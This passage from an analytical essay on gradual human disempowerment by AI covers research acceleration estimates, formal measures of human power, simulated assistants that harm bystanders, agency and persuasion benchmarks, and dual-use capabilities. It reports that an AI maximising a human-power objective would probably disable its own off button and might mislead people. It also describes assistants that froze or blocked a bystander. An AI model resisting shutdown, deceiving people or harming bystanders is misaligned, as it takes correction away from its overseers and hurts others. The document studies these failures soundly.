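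Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what people wanted. Some people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

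Kulveit replied to Davidson that people with formal power may not keep real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, regardless of who is nominally in charge. Owning capital may not help much either, since property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did notice they were losing power, and Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament over it.

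The commenter is right about the kings, but waiting could still fail if a small group gains power, which Davidson considers more likely than everyone losing it. If everyone were losing power, the powerful would have as much reason to act as anyone else, but in Davidson's more likely case, the people with the most reason to act would already have lost their wages and bargaining power. The tenant might have an excellent AI system to explain what had happened to her but no way to make anyone change it.

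Whether to act now or wait depends on whether people's ability to solve the problem grows faster than their influence shrinks. Suppose that in five years AI makes each hour of work on the problem ten times as productive, but citizens have only a fifth of their present influence. If results are proportional to both, an hour of work will achieve twice as much as it does now, so waiting is better. If citizens keep only a twentieth of their influence, an hour will achieve half as much, so acting now is better. This reasoning favours waiting on research that AI will soon do better, but acting early on voting rights or ownership, which people may be unable to secure later.

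People may also fail to notice the problem, or may not want to notice it. Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, and imagined a society in which most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. They would treat warnings as attacks and ignore studies showing that their AI was misleading them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

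### How fast AI research is accelerating

All these arguments depend partly on how much time people have. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

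METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

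In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI's help speeds up only the improvement in algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth, they must improve (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast to double total growth. That is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches her estimate.

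Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate at which researchers improve algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

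This supports Greenblatt's objection. Researchers working with AI are human-AI teams, apparently very effective ones, and their success may shorten the period in which other human-AI teams are worth having.

Google's evidence is more mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report the company published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping progress at its old rate. The pace may also have changed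 after the report, or Anthropic might be ahead of Google.

If METR is right and other developers follow Anthropic, any lead for protective tools will be shorter. In the DNA example, even the accelerated screening tool started working a month too late, because laboratories took two months to install it. If all the development work took half as long, the dangerous model would arrive in month 7.5 instead of month 15, and the tool in month 7 instead of month 14. Installation would still take two months, so the tool would start working in month 9, a month and a half too late. Laboratories could avoid this delay by preparing to install the tool while its developers were still building it.

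## What counts as human power, and can it be measured?

Sorting AI capabilities requires a way to tell whether each one leaves people with more power or less. The earlier comparison between a shopkeeper and an AI-run firm used invented scores of 15 and 40. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate real scores. Some are formulas that need a complete model of a person's situation, and others are tests of how AI assistants behave.

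### Influence over what happens next

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known formula in 2005. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions could determine what happens next:

*E* = max *M*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and *S* is the state of the world afterwards. *M* is mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about the agent's actions by seeing the result. The maximum is taken over every way the agent could choose its actions, so *E* measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes *E* as the capacity of a channel from actions to later states.

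The unit of empowerment is the bit. Suppose a woman has four buttons, and each opens a different door. Anyone who sees which door is open knows which button she pressed, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons open the same door, there are only three outcomes, so she has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If none of the buttons works, she has 0 bits.

An AI system can use this measure without knowing what a person wants, which appeals to people who build assistants. But this also means the measure counts useless influence as much as useful influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If the remote has 1,024 buttons with different effects, its owner has 10 bits of empowerment, but less than one chance in a thousand of getting what she wants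 on the first try.

Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove that the problem can become arbitrarily bad. In one of their examples, a robot decides which controls a person can use for three moves. If it blocks her four possible goals but lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to them, she has 9 bits of empowerment. If it freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals, she has 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches and block her goals.

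Empowerment also doesn't measure whether controls do what people expect. A lamp switch that does the opposite of its label 10% of the time gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment. A switch that does so 90% of the time also gives 0.53 bits, because its user could press the other side if she knew about the fault. If she didn't know, she would usually get the opposite of what she wanted.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

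Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate *C*, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for any delay. Her power is then

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent *ζ* (zeta) must be greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can rely on reaching.

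Suppose *ζ* is 2 and delay doesn't matter. Someone who is certain to be able to reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If they are certain of only one and have a 50% chance of reaching each of the other three, they have log₂ (1 + 3 × ¼), or 0.81 bits. Delay also lowers power. If each of the four certain goals took one step to reach, and a step reduced *C* by a tenth, the person would have 1.70 bits instead of 2.

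*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives an example that shows why the exponent *ζ* matters. One person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. If *ζ* is 1, both people have 1 bit of power. If *ζ* is 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has 0.

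In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that nobody can reach should not change the score, and a person's total power across two unrelated parts of life should be the sum of her power in each. These requirements lead to the logarithm and an exponent above 1, but not to the exponent's exact value. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Someone who can choose among them has 2 bits, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0. Someone whose outcome is left to pure chance has −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it.

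Since *C* depends on what people would manage to do, extra options can reduce their power. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, she picks correctly 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she picks correctly 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment in Klyubin's sense would still give her as many options as possible. A commenter on the forum post similarly argues that a piano gives most people far more power to make the music they want than software that lets them specify sound waves directly, even though the software can produce any sound.

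The two measures often agree, but not closely enough to be interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each, then ranked the situations once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was something the person might want and no control had the wrong effect. In real life the two rankings could differ much more.

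The most serious weakness of counting goals is that somebody has to list them. Suppose a landlord's app lets the tenant with the leaking roof choose among sixteen colours for her front door. If each colour counts as a goal, her power score is at least 4 bits, even though her roof still leaks. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen or manipulated list could distort the score. As a solution, they consider counting every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the list, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, and a model that distinguishes sixteen door colours has the same problem.

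### Adding up the power of several people

To judge an AI capability's effect on a whole group, researchers have to combine the scores. Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

where the sum now covers people instead of goals. The parameter *ξ* (xi) determines how much the formula penalises inequality. If *ξ* is 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, their average is the same but their combined score is about −0.09. Making the stronger person more powerful would hardly help, because the score could never rise above 0 while the other person had no choices.

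*P* can compare two ways of treating the same people, but it can't easily compare groups of different sizes. One person with 2 bits scores 2, and adding a second person with 2 bits lowers the score to 1, because the formula in effect adds up how much power people lack.

In the 2026 paper, *ξ* can be any positive number. The 2025 paper set it to at least 1, to protect each person's last bit of power. When *ξ* is 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for it. But the protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, and one falls to 0 while the other two rise above 2 bits, the combined score goes up. More generally, gains to *k* others can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit when *k* is greater than 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting each person against gains to eight billion others would require *ξ* to be about 33. Heitzig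 and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone should have some minimal rights.

The formula builds *P* from what individuals can achieve, so it can miss power that people have only when they act together. For example, a thousand workers could win a strike that none of them could win alone. Heitzig and Potham mention that a version for groups is possible, but they don't develop it.

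*P* also leaves out the power of AI systems. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI maximising it might gain more power for itself than for people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. To tell whether people were keeping up, researchers would have to score AI-run systems on the same scale, and the comparison would still depend on the units. Suppose the shopkeeper can reach 8 goals (3 bits) and the firm 32 (5 bits). The shopkeeper's share of their combined total is 37.5% if measured in bits but only 20% if measured in reachable goals.

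A measure can be useful for studying AI systems without being a good objective for them. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that pursued their measure of human power to behave well in many ways, such as keeping its commitments to people and asking them to confirm risky commands. But it would probably disable any button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed. It might also mislead people about how others were likely to behave, if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham want independent researchers to look for more failures of this kind.

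### When helping one person costs another

An assistant can increase its user's power but reduce people's total power if others lose more than the user gains. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 400 simulated worlds, each a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander moved towards their own goals, and when either reached one, a new goal appeared elsewhere. In each world, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither was trained to help or harm the bystander.

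They then measured the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead, using a version that reflects the influence the bystander's actions actually had rather than the maximum possible. They counted a world as one where helping the user disempowered the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of such worlds out of 100 for each kind of assistant.

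| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates therefore ran from 27% to 96%. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors cite a range of 27–56%, which matches the assistants that maximised empowerment.

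More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Among those that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help without blocking the bystander. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two types of assistant. Yang and her co-authors suggest that assistants pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander as interference and used the freeze to remove it. Assistants that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it. The assistant's objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable kinds.

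The assistants also caused harm in different ways. In one world, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

Yang and her colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some actions help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose an assistant chooses such actions ten more times than the random assistant does, and each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off overall. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, but it explains why the same world can be harmless with one assistant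 and harmful with another. The bystander's loss depends on how often the assistant takes these actions, not just on whether they are available.

Yang and her co-authors tried to remedy this by training the assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. They tested it in 110 worlds, and the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 worlds and had no significant effect in the rest. But users reached significantly fewer goals with it, so people might choose the ordinary assistant if companies offered both.

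These results are good evidence that a loyal assistant can disempower other people without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence of how often real assistants do so, because the bystander could not adapt to the assistant, complain or get an assistant of its own. The percentages also give only the share of worlds in which the bystander lost power, not how much it lost in each.

### Testing real assistants

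Nobody has a complete model of a real person's options, so researchers who study chatbots usually test for behaviour that seems likely to support people's control over their lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six such behaviours. An AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

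| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for missing information that the answer depends on | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
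| Encouraging learning | Guides the user towards an answer without giving it | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and his colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general progress to make models support human agency.

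The scores depend on contested judgements about what a good reply is. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the AI judge's agreement with their average rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people agreed even less with the average of the others, at 0.32. In some cases, a higher score might also not mean more power. Suppose the tenant has until tomorrow to accept her landlord's offer. An assistant that refuses to choose for her would score well for leaving an important decision to her, but a clear recommendation might help her more. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn developers not to treat the benchmark as a score to maximise.

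The benchmark tests only single replies, and an assistant that starts well may give in when the user insists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. It has 809 metrics, each of which checks for a helpful or harmful behaviour. Ten models had 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with simulated teenagers and adults. In one scenario, someone can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the model to choose. The model passes if it still invites the user to weigh the options.

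Overall, the models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They did much better at protecting privacy than at supporting users' agency or learning:

| Area | Showed helpful behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

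When a simulated student was writing a psychology paper, models analysed the data and interpreted the results but gave poor feedback on the student's own work. The models also supported independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults.

Another AI model judged the conversations. When it judged 240 conversations three times each, it reached the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. In a separate review, the majority of experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of cases. These verdicts are reliable enough to show a gap as large as the one between privacy and learning. But the simulated users were unusually persistent, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled, so models may fail less often with ordinary users.

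Companies could also learn something from records of how real people use their systems. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors propose comparing how often users get what they wanted with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose users have eight possible aims and a typical session fulfils one of them. Chance would give users the right one 12.5% of the time. If they get it 80% of the time, the outcomes must contain at least 1.72 bits of information about what users wanted, out of a possible 3. If success falls to 12.5%, this minimum drops to 0.

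The figure would also rise slightly above 0 if a system always denied people what they wanted, so the company would have to know what users had wanted and check that they were doing better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the figure for monitoring a system but not for training it, because a system rewarded for its score would learn to distort it.

### Checking whether people really decide

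The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of their power. Everyone in a company might use AI to write code and still decide what the code should do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests asking people how much control they feel they have and testing how well they can predict what an AI system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who keeps generating pictures until she likes one.

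To detect rubber-stamping, which means approving AI decisions without really checking them, the same post proposes giving people examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. The earlier insurance example assumed that the person checking claims caught every error. The insurer could test this by planting 50 bad claims among the real ones. If the reviewer caught 48, she would really be checking the AI's decisions. If she caught 5, the AI system would be making nearly all the decisions, even though her name was on them.

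This is probably the most practical proposal here, because it needs no list of goals and no model of the world. A commenter pointed out that it mainly catches errors somebody thought to plant. It also misses failures that come from the organisation. The reviewer might recognise a bad claim but stay silent for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes six months to respond.

### Whether a relative loss matters

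Measuring relative power would matter less if people could live well without much of it. English aristocrats lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them became better off, as did most other people. Retired people can live comfortably without selling their labour. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of the world combined, but the law usually protects them. If the law also protected people's property from AI-run systems, their loss might be only relative, as Bostrom argued. Some people also argue that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, so gains for AI systems could make the world better overall.

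David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, treats the aristocrats as a warning. He pointed out in an interview with Wiblin that they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

The example can support both sides, because the aristocrats lost much of their influence without becoming poor. But the people who overtook them relied on the same courts and had their own property to protect. Aristocrats in revolutionary France and Russia fared much worse. A group that loses relative power may live well for a long time, but only if those who gain power continue to allow it.

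People's comfort today is also limited evidence about a future in which nobody needs their work. Even Davidson agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture would no longer have to keep people productive and alive if AI made their labour obsolete. Like rising wages, a high standard of living might hide the danger until late. The moral argument about AI systems doesn't remove this danger and at most gives people a reason to accept it.

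### What would validate a measure

A good measure of human power should predict what people can later achieve. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 tenants in disputes with their landlords and plan to give half of them an AI representative. Before the trial starts, they use the measure to predict how much each group will gain. Six months later, they count how many tenants got the repairs, rent or new home they wanted. They also follow neighbours who had no representative, to see whether they lost out as the bystanders did in the grid worlds. Finally, they withdraw the representative from some tenants and see whether those tenants can still press a claim.

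The measure would be useful if it predicted these results better than something simpler, such as the tenants' incomes or sense of control. Its value should also stay nearly the same when researchers make a harmless change, such as splitting the goal of "a dry flat" into a dry bedroom and a dry kitchen. To test relative power, the researchers would have to repeat the trial with landlords who also had AI representatives. A measure based only on the tenants' options might predict the results of the first trial well but not those of the second.

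A six-month trial could not show whether institutions keep responding to people they no longer need, so researchers would need historical cases. They could estimate citizens' power in several countries just before oil revenue arrived, then check whether the estimates predicted how governments treated those citizens decades later. Oman would be a hard test because its people fared well under an autocrat.

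## Does the effect depend on the capability or on its use?

A trial might show that AI representatives give tenants more power, but landlords could use the same technology to take that power back. This is a problem for any list of good capabilities. Douglas's list, for example, includes superhuman mediation, but a system that can bring neighbours to an agreement can probably also talk them into a bad one. If most capabilities have an opposite use, which ones we build first matters less than who runs them and under what rules.

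Five pairs of uses show how far the problem extends. The four sorting questions apply to each pair: who directs the system, whether it still depends on the person, who else gets it, and whether the person could manage if they lost access to it.

### Mediation and persuasion

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might share, and another predicts how strongly participants would endorse each draft. Participants criticise the resulting statement, and the system revises it. In a large British study, participants rated its statements above those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, and that these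 included dissenting views and did not simply follow the majority.

That is a modest lead, and it shows that people liked the statements, not that they gained influence over a decision. The system also doesn't inform anyone, so a misinformed group might agree on a mistake. An example system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the system's goal as common ground, meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion but may not deeply believe. This is a reasonable basis for a vote or a negotiation, but a sponsor could present it as firm agreement. The critic Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas did not want people to steer discussion towards it.

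Whoever runs the mediator can also influence which statement people see. Suppose tenants and landlords discuss a new rent rule, and the mediator predicts that 80% of them would endorse draft A, 77% draft B and 74% draft C. A neutral mediator would show them A. If a landlords' association runs the mediator and C favours landlords, the association can show them C instead, and most people will still endorse it. Participants couldn't tell from C alone that a more popular draft existed. They would need to see all the drafts and their scores.

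Persuasion relies on a similar ability to predict how people will respond to words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems tried to persuade people by supplying information, the strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most effective. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

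In the table, each shift is relative to a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

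AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' abilities had not changed, so the difference came from how they were used. A similar limit would barely affect an AI mediator, which writes only one statement per round, but it would not stop a campaign from using AI to hold a million conversations at once, each at human speed.

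The sorting questions separate the two uses fairly well. A mediator needs people's opinions, and a group that lost its mediator could go back to ordinary meetings. A persuader needs only a vote or a donation, and the person it talks to doesn't direct it. Rival campaigns could buy persuaders too, so voters might hear both sides, unless one campaign could afford far more conversations. The difference between the uses could shrink. *Habermolt* points out that people still have to read, write and return to a discussion, and proposes that AI representatives do this for them. A tenant's representative might then accept a rent rule for reasons she had never read.

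### Synthesising information and watching people

AI that can read millions of records can help citizens and governments monitor each other. For example, Forethought suggests using detailed information about each person to improve contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infectious. But a record of who met whom during an outbreak may also show who attended a union meeting.

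Privacy-preserving methods can reduce this danger. Forethought proposes using AI monitoring to check that nobody is building extremely destructive weapons, while avoiding the usual privacy problems of surveillance. For example, a system could read everything in a secure environment and release only an alarm.

Suppose such a system reads the messages of ten million people, 100 of whom are building weapons. It catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. Investigators receive about 10,100 names and never see anyone else's messages. For nearly everyone, this is much better than having officers read their mail. But about 99% of the people on the list are innocent, and they would struggle to clear their names without knowing why the system flagged them.

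These methods limit what the operator sees but not what the operator may ask. A government could switch from asking who is building a weapon to asking who is organising a strike, and it would get a list of names under the same privacy protections. People may also face more checks once each check is less intrusive. For example, a landlord who can have a tenant prove that she earns three times the rent without showing her payslips learns less about her than before, but he may then ask her to prove ten other things.

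Forethought wants an oversight body to check an agency's records, and the same methods would help it do so. An agency often has a good reason to refuse access, because the records contain other people's private information, but that reason is much weaker if no human sees the records. The law would still have to make the agency cooperate, and the oversight body would need to control which questions are asked.

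Surveillance does badly on the sorting questions because the people being watched don't direct it and can't withdraw from it. AI also reduces the need for clerks and informants, who might refuse an order or warn a friend. Governments and large firms hold most of the data, so they probably gain more than a citizens' group does when AI gets better at synthesizing data in general. Privacy methods change that only if the group can use them on the government's records.

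### Finding flaws in software

AI's ability to find software flaws had a serious test in 2026. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Every fix had drawbacks, and the small security team couldn't agree on one.

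On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP. Twelve days later, Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a Google team later found the flaws independently using models from both Google and OpenAI.

Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Developers first sent fixes privately to the largest web hosts, then released them to everyone on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attack attempts to 17 October, four days before the public release, so the defenders had a lead of at most 67 days.

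The damage seems to have been smaller than many people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attack requests by 26 October. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had made easy to attack, but nobody had reported widespread success against real servers. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency but later withdrew the claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). On 28 October, however, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to enter a network linked to the US government, and that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. In November, PHP's developers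 fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for the original two, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

OpenAI presented the case as evidence that AI can help defenders find serious flaws before criminals do. AI did help defenders here, but the same capability may not favor them in general. Calif used only publicly available models, with no special tools, and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. A skilled attacker could have done the same. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

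Giving defenders better models might preserve their lead. OpenAI restricts its strongest security model to verified defenders, but this gives them only a small advantage if its test results reflect real attacks. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that the model reproduced known flaws in 85.6% of test cases, compared with 81.8% for the standard GPT-5.5.

People's time may now be the more serious limit. From July to October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme that paid for Calif's audit, security engineers check AI's findings before passing them to developers. Without that help, a tool that finds more flaws could leave a small team further behind.

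The defensive use looks good on the sorting questions. It still needs PHP's developers, and their repairs would keep working if OpenAI withdrew its support. But attackers gain the same ability, and some website owners get the protection later than others. A shopkeeper who runs her own website could install the repair only after its public release, and attacks increased soon afterward. A firm that uses a large hosting company may already have had the repair for weeks.

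### Binding promises and binding threats

Many useful deals fail because one side can't trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose a tenant would stay two more years if her landlord spent $3,000 on the leaking roof, and her staying would be worth the money to him. But she might leave for a cheaper flat once the roof is fixed, so he never starts the work. An AI system could hold some of her savings and pay them to him if she left early. She would have less freedom to change her mind, but both would be better off.

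The landlord could use the same kind of system to threaten to evict anyone who joins the tenants' union. Each eviction would leave a flat empty and cost him $5,000, so nobody believes he would do it. If he gives the decision to a system that he can't switch off, the tenants have to believe the threat, so nobody joins the union and he never pays the $5,000.

A threat can therefore demand less of the person making it than a promise does. The tenant has to keep her promise by staying, but the landlord doesn't have to carry out his threat if it works, so he can make it in all four thousand flats at once. The tenants could respond by binding themselves to a rent strike if he evicts anyone. If they do this first, he may decide not to make his threat. If both sides commit themselves before hearing about the other's plan, he evicts the union's members, the other tenants stop paying, and both sides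 end up worse off.

Forethought recommends tools for coordination, but warns of this kind of race to extort and of people locking in choices before they are wise enough to make them. Its warning about small cliques applies especially to commitment tools. Conspirators usually have trouble trusting each other, because any of them might gain by betraying the rest. Commitment tools could remove this problem by letting ten officers, for example, bind themselves to seize the parliament on the same morning.

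One possible safeguard is to enforce a commitment only if everyone it could penalise has agreed to it. This would allow the tenant's deal and block the landlord's threat. But the landlord could put the threat in the lease, and a tenant with nowhere else to live might sign it. The rule would also allow the officers' pact, because the penalties for breaking it fall on the officers, who all agreed to it. To block the pact, an enforcer would have to consider everyone it might harm, which would require political judgements that somebody could abuse.

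Being able to withdraw usually protects people, but others have little reason to rely on a commitment that is easy to withdraw. Time limits could help, since the tenant's promise needs to last only two years. A treaty to slow AI might need to last much longer, and so might a later generation's right to change it.

### Automated research for safety and for capability

Automated research can make AI safer or more capable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to try to reduce ten failures of small language models, including deception and sycophancy, here meaning accepting a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several tests and tried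 again. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers together covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running an agent's AI model cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

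The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may have been luck. For example, if 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would probably be about five points too high. The result is still good evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply when someone has already defined success.

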